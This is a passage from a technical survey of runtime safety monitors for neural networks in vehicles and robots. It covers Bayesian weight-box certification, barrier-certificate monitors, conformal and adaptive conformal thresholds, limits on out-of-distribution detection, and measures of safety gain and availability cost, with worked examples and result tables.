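where w is a random draw from the approximate posterior. A network with fixed weights either keeps all of T inside S or it does not. As *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also proves in a few lines, P_safe is therefore the posterior probability of the set of safe weights.

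Nobody can compute that set exactly for a realistic network, but a program can find parts of it:

1. Draw one setting of the weights from the posterior and widen each weight into an interval, which gives a box of weights.
2. Calculate the range of outputs for all inputs in T and all weights in the box, layer by layer.
3. Keep the box if the whole range lies inside S.
4. Repeat this many times, merge boxes that overlap, and add up their posterior probabilities.

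Every box that the program keeps contains only safe weights, so their total probability is a lower bound on P_safe. For example, let the network be f(x) = wx, with inputs between 1 and 2 and safe outputs between 0 and 3. Suppose w is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25. The box from 0.5 to 1.5 gives outputs between 0.5 and 3, so it is safe, and its probability of 95.4 percent is a lower bound. The full set of safe weights runs from 0 to 1.5, so P_safe is 97.7 percent.

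The CARLA study used 738 sampled networks to produce an estimate for one image, with a margin of error. The new bound covers every input in T, and it has no sampling error if the weights are independent and normally distributed under the posterior. For other posteriors, the program has to estimate the probability of the boxes by sampling, so the bound also has a margin of error.

The bound is harder to obtain for large networks because a box's probability is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. With 1,000 weights, a single box that contains 97 percent of the posterior must extend about 4.2 standard deviations on either side of each mean. Intervals this wide can produce a range of outputs too large to fit inside S.

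Wicker and colleagues applied the method to a network that advises pilots on avoiding another aircraft. It has four inputs, including the vertical separation and both aircraft's vertical movement, and nine possible advisories. In two regions, where the correct advisory was a rapid descent or a rapid climb, they proved that at least 97 percent of the posterior gives that advisory throughout the region. In two others, they proved that at least 99.99 percent never recommends a specified wrong manoeuvre. Each calculation took between 26 and 136 seconds. A tighter way of bounding the outputs raised the figures for the first two regions to 98 and 98.7 percent but took about five times as long.

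These times are too long to allow a new proof for every input in flight. Engineers can complete the proof for a region of inputs on the ground, so the monitor only has to check that the four inputs lie inside that region.

Such bounds are much harder to prove for images. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers, the bound exceeded 90 percent for more than half of 100 test images, but T allowed each pixel to change by only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

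A monitor that uses the average prediction needs a slightly different bound, which *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* provides. Suppose the weight boxes contain 97 percent of the posterior, and every network in them gives a label a probability of at least 0.9 throughout T. Even if all other networks give the label a probability of 0, the average probability is at least 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873.

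### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

A proof about single outputs does not show where a vehicle ends up after many steps. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) extends weight boxes to whole trajectories. A separate policy selects the action π(x) in the current state x, and the Bayesian network predicts the next state x′ from x and π(x).

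Let Vₖ(x) be the probability that a vehicle in state x at step k reaches the goal by step N without entering a dangerous state. At the last step, V_N is 1 inside the goal and 0 everywhere else. At earlier steps, Vₖ is 1 in the goal, 0 in dangerous states, and otherwise

Vₖ(x) = ∫ Vₖ₊₁(x′) p(x′ | x, π(x)) dx′.

The probability at each step is the average of the next step's probabilities over all the states the model predicts, so a program can calculate backwards from the goal.

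The integral has no exact solution for a neural network, so the program divides the states into small cells and calculates a lower bound for each. If at least 95 percent of the posterior leads from anywhere in cell B straight into the goal, the bound for B is 0.95. If at least 90 percent of the posterior leads from anywhere in cell A into B, the bound for A is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The program also multiplies by the probability that random disturbances stay within a chosen range. A monitor could then look up the vehicle's current cell and accept the policy's action only if the stored bound is high enough.

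The bound can be much lower than the real probability. In a simulated hovercraft task, all 100 test runs succeeded, but the average bound for the cells where they started was 0.67. Adjusting the policy to raise the bound brought it to 0.97.

*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on a small object that two forces push across a plane with obstacles. It compares a policy trained for rewards with one chosen to maximise the bound.

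| Obstacles | Policy | Simulated runs that succeeded | Average lower bound | States with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | trained for rewards | 79% | 0.21 | 64% |
| One | chosen for the bound | 94% | 0.79 | 81% |
| Three | trained for rewards | 81% | 0.19 | 48% |
| Three | chosen for the bound | 94% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Zigzag of five triangles | trained for rewards | 82% | 0.19 | 19% |
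| Zigzag of five triangles | chosen for the bound | 100% | 0.71 | 91% |

Maximising the bound more than tripled it and made the policies more successful in simulation. But each certification over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, for an object with only two position values and two velocities. Dividing the range of each value into 50 intervals gives 6.25 million cells for four values, and would give over 15 billion for six.

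### The proof is only as good as the model

All these bounds apply to journeys that the Bayesian network predicts. If the training data contain no ice, the network may predict normal braking on ice, and the proof will rely on that incorrect prediction.

An overconfident model can produce a better certificate. For the single obstacle, Wicker and colleagues trained the model with both variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Variational inference, which tends to underestimate uncertainty, gave 5 to 10 times less epistemic uncertainty. The average bound for the reward-trained policy was 0.40 with variational inference and 0.21 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but the success rates were similar, at 83 and 79 percent. Part of the higher bound therefore probably comes from the narrower posterior rather than safer behaviour, so engineers should not compare certificates based on different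 posteriors.

The calculation also assumes that the model draws new weights at every step. Suppose half of the posterior predicts a drift of one centimetre to the left per step and the other half predicts the same drift to the right. With new weights at every step, the drifts largely cancel, and the typical deviation after 25 steps is 5 centimetres. A real vehicle that drifted steadily to one side would be 25 centimetres off course. The bound is therefore valid for the model with changing weights, but may not hold for a vehicle with fixed, unknown behaviour.

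### Verifying a safety certificate during operation

Engineers can also prove safety with a certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. One common kind, called a barrier function, is at least 0 in all starting states and below 0 in all unsafe states. B must also never decrease when it is exactly 0. B then never falls below 0, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

For a car that approaches a wall at speed v from a distance d, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, one such function is B = d − v²/10, where v²/10 is the braking distance. At 10 metres per second and 20 metres from the wall, B is 10. If the car brakes fully when B reaches 0, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays at 0 and the car stops at the wall. Weaker braking would make B negative.

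For complicated systems, a neural network can learn B, but someone still has to prove that it meets the conditions in every relevant state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, avoid checking all states in advance. Their monitor checks only the states that the system could reach soon:

1. It uses a model of the dynamics and limits on the control inputs to calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach within the look-ahead time.
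2. If this region contains no unsafe state, the system continues.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B is 0.
4. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, so the monitor can verify the conditions around that point by solving linear inequalities.
5. It then moves on to neighbouring linear pieces, whose patterns differ in one neuron, until it has checked the part of the boundary that the system could reach. If any piece fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

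The method does not need access to the controller's internal workings.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu prove that when the monitor accepts an input, the certificate is valid along the system's path for the next h seconds, where h is the warning time the fail-safe needs. The monitor reads the state every ε seconds, and each check covers the next 2ε + h seconds. The check can take up to ε seconds, and its result must remain valid for another ε seconds until the next result arrives, which leaves h seconds of warning. The theorem assumes that the predicted region contains the path, that the verifier is correct, and that every check finishes in time.

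The method was tested on a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying within its line of sight. A conventional tool took 50 and 253 seconds to verify two small certificates for all states. It ran for more than two hours without a result on an eight-layer network, and took six seconds to show that a 16-layer network was invalid. The online monitor found no violations for the two valid certificates in 323 runs from random starting states. The table shows how many runs led to a failed check for the larger networks.

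| Look-ahead | Eight layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 5 | 5 |
| 8 seconds | 26 | 31 |
| 12 seconds | 63 | 68 |
| 16 seconds | 113 | 124 |
| 20 seconds | 164 | 181 |

The monitor showed that the eight-layer certificate was invalid, which the conventional tool had failed to do in two hours. But a failed check does not mean the satellite was about to leave the safe region. With a longer look-ahead, the predicted region includes more states the satellite will never visit, so some of these warnings may be unnecessary. A shorter look-ahead avoids them but leaves less time to react.

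Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the control interval of 100 milliseconds. However, the theorem requires every check to finish in time, which an average cannot establish. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu warn that checks can take longer near the boundary of the certified region, where the monitor may have to verify many linear pieces. The fail-safe also has the least time to act there.

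### Testing a certificate without a model

The satellite monitor still depends on a model of orbital motion. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use only the states the system passes through. Their certificates are for systems with random disturbances and have the opposite sign convention. B must never be negative, it must be at least 1 in unsafe states, and its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a system that starts at x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀).

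The monitor tests the condition on the expected value by placing imaginary bets that B will rise. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies the score at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the change in B and λ ≥ 0 is a stake chosen before the step. If the certificate is valid, the expected value of each factor is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, and a valid certificate triggers a false alarm in at most 5 percent of runs, however long they last.

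With λ = 1/B at every step, the score equals the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.1, this score reaches 20 only when B is 2, twice the minimum for unsafe states. Cao and colleagues therefore adapt the stake to recent changes and stop betting while B is falling. If B falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.4, the score with λ = 1/B ends at 4. A monitor that bets nothing during the fall and the maximum during the climb would reach 20.

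In a test with a vision-language-action policy, the monitor and a predefined intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and added 0.43 milliseconds per step. Acceptance by this monitor means much less than in the satellite method, because it shows only that the evidence against the certificate is still weak. Cao and colleagues note that a system can move towards an unsafe state without an alarm, as long as the observed changes in B are consistent with a valid certificate.

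## Statistical guarantees on false alarms and misses

The betting monitor of Cao and colleagues can limit false alarms because a valid certificate restricts how B may change. No such restriction applies to neuron values, but held-out data still makes it possible to limit how often a box monitor rejects a correct output. This argument holds for any network and any distribution of images, assuming only that the order of the data carries no information.

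### A bound for boxes

Suppose an engineer records one neuron's value for each of n images held out from training, and then a new image arrives. The n + 1 images are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution, as is the case for independent images from one process. If they are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new value exceeds all the held-out values with probability at most 1/(n + 1), since ties can only lower it.

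The same reasoning applies to the smallest value. A box over d neurons has 2d limits, and an image falls outside the box if it breaks any of them. Adding up the probabilities gives

P(the monitor rejects a familiar input) ≤ 2d/(n + 1).

For 40 neurons and 6,000 held-out images, this bound is 80/6,001, or about 1.3 percent. To bound false alarms for a monitor with one box per class, the engineer builds each box from held-out images of that class that the network labels correctly. Only those images count toward n, so with 1,000 of them the bound rises to 8 percent.

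Clustering weakens the bound further. If k cluster centres are fixed in advance, at most 2dk of the n + 1 images can be the only image at a limit of some box, so the bound becomes 2dk/(n + 1). In the first example, the bound is 4 percent with three clusters but 93 percent with 70, which is too weak to be useful. The true rate is probably lower, because an image that is extreme in one neuron is often extreme in others.

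Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling build their boxes from the network's own training data, so the argument fails. The weights depend on the training images but not on the new one, so the new image is no longer interchangeable with the others. For example, a network could memorise its training set so thoroughly that one neuron has the value 1 for every training stop sign, while new stop signs give values between 0.7 and 0.99. The interval for that neuron would have zero width, and the monitor would reject every new stop sign, however large n is.

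### Conformal prediction for any score

An engineer can keep boxes built from training data by using held-out data only to set a threshold, for example on how far a vector lies outside its box. This is conformal prediction, and it works for any score that is higher for more suspicious inputs, including mutual information, dropout variance and kernel variance:

1. Compute the score for n held-out inputs that the network handles correctly.
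2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.
3. In operation, reject any prediction whose score is above that value.

The score of a new, correctly handled input is equally likely to take any rank among the held-out scores, so the monitor raises a false alarm on it with probability at most ε. With 99 held-out inputs and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The method needs at least 1/ε − 1 held-out inputs, which is 19 for ε = 0.05. With fewer, k is larger than n and the monitor cannot reject any input.

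The probability ε is an average over all the held-out sets the engineer might have drawn. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that the false-alarm rate varies from one set to another according to a beta distribution. With 99 inputs in the set, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, so one team's threshold might produce 3 percent false alarms and another's 7 percent. With 6,000 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

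The guarantee holds however bad the score is. A monitor that drew a random number for each image and rejected the highest 5 percent would satisfy it but catch only 5 percent of the network's errors.

### Why misses are harder to bound

No useful monitor has a limit on misses that holds for every distribution of inputs and true answers. If a monitor accepts even one input x, the car could enter conditions that keep producing x while the network's answer to x is wrong, and the monitor would then miss every time. Only a monitor that rejects every input avoids this.

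A change in conditions can also invalidate a limit on false alarms, but engineers can collect more of the data that this limit depends on. Correct answers in ordinary conditions are plentiful, and engineers can often reasonably assume that future ones will resemble them. Errors are rare, and the most dangerous ones may come from situations that nobody has recorded, such as the overturned trailer.

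In a related problem, a detector learns from familiar inputs alone and must then recognise novel ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It defines the problem as learnable if some method's error approaches the best achievable error as training data grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

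Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that the problem is not learnable if every pair of familiar and novel input distributions is allowed. The difficulty is that the two distributions can overlap. Suppose images of an empty grey road make up 10 percent of familiar inputs and 30 percent of novel ones, and a share α of all inputs is novel. Accepting these images causes an error rate of 0.3α, and rejecting them causes 0.1(1 − α), so rejecting is better only if α is above 0.25. The training data contain no novel inputs, so a learner cannot estimate α or the 30 percent from them.

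Even when overlap is ruled out, Fang and colleagues prove that detectors based on fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the negative result to detectors of any kind, even if the amount of data needed may differ from one distribution to another. Any finite set of recordings fits infinitely many pairs of distributions, so an image that lies between two recorded ones could be novel, or it could be a familiar image that nobody has captured yet.

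The problem becomes learnable if every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts everything within τ of a recorded input then never accepts a novel input, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as more inputs are recorded. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of limited size, one fixed number of recordings is enough to reach a given false-alarm rate for all such distributions. That number can be enormous, because dividing the range of each of 40 neurons in half gives about a trillion cells to fill.

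Garov and Chaudhuri also consider familiar inputs that follow a continuous distribution and fill a convex region, one with no dents or holes. The detector can then accept the smallest convex region around the recorded vectors. A box is generally larger than this region and can include novel inputs in its corners. For the convex case, they prove that no fixed number of recordings is enough for every distribution.

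Familiar data cannot confirm either assumption. A gap is especially doubtful for neuron values, because feature collapse can close it. The theorems also cover only novelty, not the network's errors on familiar inputs.

### Guarantees from recorded failures

An engineer who has examples of failure can bound misses by applying the rank argument to those examples. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a system that warns drivers. A model predicts where the surrounding vehicles will go, and the score is the predicted distance to the nearest one. A situation counts as dangerous if the true distance would fall below a chosen limit unless someone acted.

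Suppose the engineer has recorded 30 dangerous situations, and the monitor warns whenever the predicted distance is no greater than the largest distance predicted for those 30. The predicted distance in a new dangerous situation exceeds that value with probability at most 1/31, so the monitor misses at most about 3.2 percent of dangers on average. This limit holds even if the prediction model is poor, though a worse model leads to more unnecessary warnings. Luo and colleagues report false alarm rates below 1 percent for many settings in driver warning and robotic grasping.

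A perfect score on 30 tests proves little, because a fixed monitor that missed 5 percent of dangers would still catch all 30 with a probability of 0.95³⁰, or 21 percent. The conformal guarantee is similarly limited because it averages over possible sets of examples. If the examples are independent, the threshold set from a particular 30 also has a 21 percent chance of missing more than 5 percent of dangers.

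Luo and colleagues argue that the average is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one such danger. It is less adequate for the owner of a large fleet, because every car may share a threshold that happens to miss more dangers than average, and misses in similar situations can occur together. They found little correlation between misses in two real driving datasets, but the theorem does not rule out such correlation.

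Feldman and colleagues' method needs even less preparation. A person watches a robot and stops it when its behaviour looks unsafe, and the system records the robot's state at that moment. In operation, the system warns when the robot's state comes within a distance r of any recorded state. About 25 recorded failures are enough, and with 25 the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8 percent. The team tested the method on a quadcopter that sometimes failed to fly through a gate, using image data and a person's labels on videos.

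The method sets r from the distances between the recorded failures, without holding any back. Reusing the data is valid because the calculation treats the recorded failures and the new one alike, so swapping any two of them doesn't change the result. Getting the same symmetry with a trained network would require retraining it for every new input.

Both methods assume that future failures are exchangeable with the recorded ones, so a guarantee based on thirty failures recorded on dry motorways does not extend to icy roads. A new version of the controller may also fail in different situations, in which case the old failures are a poor sample of the new ones.

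### Conformal and Bayesian monitors on six systems

*Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) compares conformal scores with Bayesian ones. The networks predict whether a system could reach an unsafe state within a given time. The six test systems are hybrid, meaning they combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. They range from an inverted pendulum with two variables to a helicopter model with 29. A simulator or a verification tool supplied the true labels for 20,000 states in most systems and 100,000 for the helicopter.

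The conformal version gives each possible label a p-value, which is the share of held-out examples that fit their true label no better than the new state fits the label being tested. Suppose the network gives "safe" a probability of 0.97 and "unsafe" 0.03. If it gave the true label 0.97 or less on 200 of 999 held-out examples, the p-value of "safe" is (200 + 1)/1,000, or about 0.2. If it gave the true label 0.03 or less on only four, the p-value of "unsafe" is 0.005. A prediction is more trustworthy when the predicted label has a high p-value and the other label has a low one. A small classifier, trained on held-out data, learns which combinations of p-values indicate an error.

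The Bayesian version instead computes the mean and variance of the predictions of 100 sampled networks and passes them to another type of classifier. The table gives the percentage of errors each monitor caught and the percentage of all predictions it rejected, on 10,000 test states per system.

| System | Conformal: caught | Conformal: rejected | Variational: caught | Variational: rejected | Hamiltonian: caught | Hamiltonian: rejected |
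|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 100 | 5.4 | 84 | 1.5 | 97 | 9.7 |
| Artificial pancreas | 100 | 5.0 | 97 | 5.4 | 97 | 9.3 |
| Cruise control | 100 | 3.6 | 91 | 3.7 | 98 | 7.8 |
| Three water tanks | 100 | 4.4 | 75 | 1.1 | 93 | 6.6 |
| Helicopter | 97 | 6.1 | 84 | 13.6 | 92 | 16.0 |
| Spiking neuron | 100 | 4.0 | 86 | 6.0 | 99 | 21.8 |

The conformal version caught the largest share of errors on every system. On two systems, variational inference rejected far fewer predictions but missed 16 and 25 percent of the errors. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo caught more errors than variational inference on most systems, but it also rejected many more predictions.

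Most rejections were false alarms even for the best monitor. The pendulum network made about 45 errors in 10,000 predictions, and the monitor rejected 537 predictions to catch them. Retraining the networks on the rejected states reduced the conformal version's rejection rate to between 0.5 and 4.5 percent, and that version still caught every error on all systems except the helicopter.

These catch rates are measured, not guaranteed, because conformal prediction guarantees the behaviour of the p-values but not of the classifier that turns them into a decision. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using conformal rather than Bayesian uncertainty, because the two versions used different networks and classifiers, and the Bayesian networks usually made more errors to begin with. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the gap to several approximations in the Bayesian version, and they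 expect that version to do better when measurements are noisy or incomplete.

The Bayesian version was also harder to tune. When the team added randomly chosen training data for the water tanks without adjusting the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo settings, the share of errors caught fell from 97 to 53 percent. It rose to 96 percent after they changed the settings.

### Frames, drives and interventions

The test states in that study were independent samples, but consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. At ten frames a second, 6,000 frames cover ten minutes of driving, perhaps all on one road in similar light. Using n = 6,000 in the bound for boxes would then greatly overstate the evidence.

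One fix is to calibrate on a single frame from each of many separate drives. A frame from a new drive is then exchangeable with these frames, even though it resembles the frames around it. The limit on the false-alarm rate holds for each frame separately, but false alarms may still arrive in long runs.

Another fix is to treat a whole drive as one example. If an engineer records the highest score in each of 19 successful drives and uses the largest as the threshold, the probability that a new successful drive ever exceeds it is at most 5 percent. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a more refined version for robot arms, with a threshold that varies during the run because scores are often lowest at the start.

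Römer and colleagues' monitor combines two scores, one for unfamiliar observations and one for indecision among the policy's generated actions. It raises an alarm only if both scores are above their thresholds. Requiring both cannot increase the probability of a false alarm, so the combination keeps the false-alarm limit that each score has alone. The method needs no recorded failures, so its guarantee does not cover misses. The guarantee still assumes that new successful runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

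Interventions break this assumption. If the monitor rejects an output and the car brakes, the later images come from a slower car than any in the recordings. A limit for whole drives still holds up to the first alarm, because the monitor has changed nothing until then. After that, the engineer needs recordings of drives in which the fallback also acted. Luo and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining danger in terms of what would have happened without a warning. But once drivers heed the warnings, engineers can find that out only with a simulator.

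### Allowing for a limited shift

Conditions also drift between recording and operation. If the engineer knows that the drift changes the probability of any event by at most η, a threshold with a false alarm rate of ε before the drift has a rate of at most ε + η after it. To keep the rate to at most 10 percent with η = 0.08, the engineer must aim for 2 percent, which requires at least 49 held-out examples instead of 9. This method assumes a known limit on the drift instead of exchangeability, and it cannot work if η is as large as the target rate.

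Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, tested a robust method of this kind, which Zhao and colleagues had proposed in 2024. The shift they estimated in two simulated racing studies exceeded 0.1 in every setting, so the method could not provide any guarantee at the target of 10 percent.

### Adaptive thresholds in two racing studies

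Lin and colleagues therefore used adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. Their monitor predicts a car's next five positions and how close it will come to an obstacle. It subtracts a safety margin, based on the errors of earlier predictions, and raises an alarm if the remaining distance is too small. Once the true distance is known, it adjusts the margin through the rule

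εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − eₜ).

Here ε is the target error rate and εₜ is the rate the monitor currently uses to set its margin. The error eₜ is 1 if the car came closer than the margin allowed for and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. An error lowers εₜ, which widens the margin, and each success narrows it slightly.

Adding up the updates over T steps shows why this works for any data:

(1/T) Σₜ eₜ − ε = (ε₁ − ε_T₊₁) / (γT).

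The rate εₜ stays bounded. If it falls below 0, the margin becomes unlimited, so no error can occur and the next update raises the rate. If it rises above 1, an error is certain, so the next update lowers the rate. The right side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if conditions change at every step.

With the team's values, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the average error rate over T steps is within 181/T of the target. Runs in the first racing study lasted at most 200 steps, which is too short for the theorem to rule out any error rate from 0 to 100 percent. Guaranteeing an error rate within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 steps, or about half an hour at ten steps a second.

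The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so the margin could be wide enough on every straight and too small in most sharp corners. Even a monitor that did not use its inputs would meet a 90% target if it repeatedly gave nine unlimited margins followed by one that was certain to fail.

In the first study, a small car drove through hallways using 21 laser measurements, some of which the team removed or made noisy. In the second, a race car shared a track with more vehicles than it had trained with. The table shows the percentage of safety violations that each monitor flagged in advance and the percentage of its alarms that were justified.

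| Method | Five lasers missing: caught | Justified | Noisy lasers: caught | Justified | Five other cars: caught | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 48 | 100 | 79 | 97 | 82 | 71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 56 | 85 | 90 | 79 | 90 | 67 |
| Robust to bounded shift | 45 | 87 | 63 | 87 | 77 | 71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 56 | 92 | 96 | 61 | 97 | 54 |
| Adaptive, with retrained predictor | 94 | 76 | 98 | 79 | 98 | 59 |

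The adaptive margin caught more violations than the ordinary one in two of the three settings, but a larger share of its alarms were false. With five lasers missing, it caught no more than the ordinary margin, and the improvement from 56 to 94 percent came entirely from retraining the predictor on its largest errors. The robust version's results are hard to interpret because they varied widely between trials, and it caught fewer violations than the ordinary version even though its margin should be wider.

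Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumptions about the data distribution, but it requires the true outcome soon after each prediction. A car can measure its distance to a wall half a second later, but it does not learn whether a shape it classified as a shadow was a pedestrian. If an alarm makes the car brake, the car also never observes what would have happened without braking. The racing studies avoided this problem because the monitor's alarms did not change the recorded drives.

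### Alarms that stay valid at any stopping time

The certificate monitor that Cao and colleagues published in October 2026 needs no held-out data or later labels. Its limit on false alarms holds at any stopping time, so an alarm can end a run at any moment. Successive steps may depend on each other in any way, because the guarantee uses only the betting rules and the condition that a valid certificate is not expected to increase, given the run so far.

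In simulations with a valid certificate and a 5 percent limit on the probability of a false alarm, the highest false alarm rate across 1,000 starting states was 0.9 percent. But the limit applies to each run separately. To limit the probability of any false alarm in 1,000 runs to 5 percent, an operator would have to raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 20,000, which would delay detection.

The monitor can also use a threshold that changes during the run. Cao and colleagues tested this on a robot arm with deliberate faults, such as rotated commands or a constant force on the hand. Of 180 faulty runs, 46.1 percent left the permitted workspace when nothing stopped the arm. The table shows how many still left it when an alarm locked the arm's brakes. Every threshold in the table ends at 10.

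| Setting | Threshold at the start | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 3.7 | 27% | 10.6% |
| Standard | 10 | 10% | 22.2% |
| Patient | 546 | 10% | 36.1% |

The best result therefore comes from the setting with the weakest guarantee, although the impatient monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults. It also has no guaranteed limit on misses. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to stop it. On another test system with an invalid certificate, the monitor raised alarms in 47 percent of runs, none of which would have become unsafe.

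## How many actual errors monitors catch

No guarantee limits how many errors a monitor misses in conditions nobody has recorded, so engineers have to run the monitor on labelled data and count the errors it misses. Benchmarks such as OpenOOD test only whether a monitor detects novel inputs, so a monitor can do well on them and still accept many of the network's errors.

### A perfect novelty detector

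Guérin and colleagues measured this gap with a detector that is always right about novelty. They didn't have to build one, because they already knew which test images were unfamiliar. They paired each of three sets of small images with nine unfamiliar sets. Three of the nine contained new kinds of object, three contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are slight alterations designed to make a network fail. Using two network architectures for each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

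The perfect detector rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. In most scenarios with new objects, it missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, because the network also misclassifies familiar images. It missed a larger share in the scenarios with altered images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

The share of errors a novelty detector misses depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a network is wrong on 8 percent of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object, and a perfect detector flags all the new objects and nothing else. In a test with 1,000 images of each type, the detector misses 80 of 1,080 errors, or 7 percent. With 1,000 familiar images and only 10 of new objects, it misses 80 of 90, or 89 percent. New kinds of object are rare on an ordinary drive, so even a perfect detector could miss most of the errors there.

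Scoring monitors on how well they detect novelty can also lead a team to choose the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues compared boxes with a Mahalanobis distance and four scores based on the network's outputs. Boxes clearly caught the largest share of errors, but did not stand out at detecting novelty. The other five monitors had an advantage, because each used the threshold that best balanced caught cases against false alarms. Finding that threshold takes labelled examples of what the monitor should reject.

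A simple box monitor without clustering caught 77 percent of the errors on average, and 68 percent of its rejections were justified. Including misclassified training images when building the boxes lowered the share of errors caught to 75 percent. One of the networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but such images tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes.

The test should still include unfamiliar images. Ferreira and colleagues recommend including every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may catch errors well in fog but poorly under sensor noise.

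### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Errors differ in their consequences. Reading a 30 sign as a 20 sign is less serious than reading a stop sign as a 30 sign. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore define three measures based on what happens after a prediction. Let S be the total safety score of everything that follows, and let M be the total progress the system makes with its task. Averaged over all situations in the operational design domain,

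safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(network alone),

residual hazard = S(perfect network) − S(with monitor),

availability cost = M(network alone) − M(with monitor).

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor.

Researchers usually score each image as 0 or 1 because they can't calculate every consequence of a prediction. The safety gain is the share of images that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects. The residual hazard is the share of misses, and the availability cost is the share of false alarms. All three are shares of all images, so a safety gain of 0.04 could mean that the monitor catches a fifth of the network's errors or nearly all of them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies these measures to a monitor for driving.

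A positive safety gain does not prove that a monitor can recognise errors, because random rejections also catch some. A useful check is the share of accepted images that are wrong:

residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost).

For example, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor based on a classifier's neuron values on photographs with altered lighting. It had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. The network was wrong on 32.5 percent of all the images, and the formula gives 32.5 percent for the accepted ones too. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have worked equally well. (The team built this monitor to demonstrate the measures, not to perform well.)

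### Counting images and counting crashes

A monitor that scores well on single images can score poorly on whole drives. Guerin and colleagues showed this in the CARLA simulator, with a car that brakes when a detector finds a pedestrian in its path. The monitor stops the car if the image loses contrast or if detections appear too suddenly to be plausible. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the team disturbed the camera image with smoke, glare, missing pixels or other faults.

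| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Crashes and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors when scored image by image, with few false alarms. But it prevented only about four of the eight crashes, and it cut driving time by 80 percent. The simulated car stops at the first alarm and never restarts, so if false alarms occurred at random in 6.5 percent of frames, about half of all drives would end within ten frames. A car that could resume driving would lose less time.

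False alarms can reduce safety. In another of the team's tests, a drone chooses an emergency landing zone, and its monitor rejects zones that seem to contain roads or buildings. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when measured across candidate zones, but only about a third when measured by where the drone would land, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left only worse options.

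### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the image-based version of the three measures for their runway detector, a small network from the YOLO family. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or reported one that wasn't there. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box was at least 70 percent of the total area the two boxes covered.

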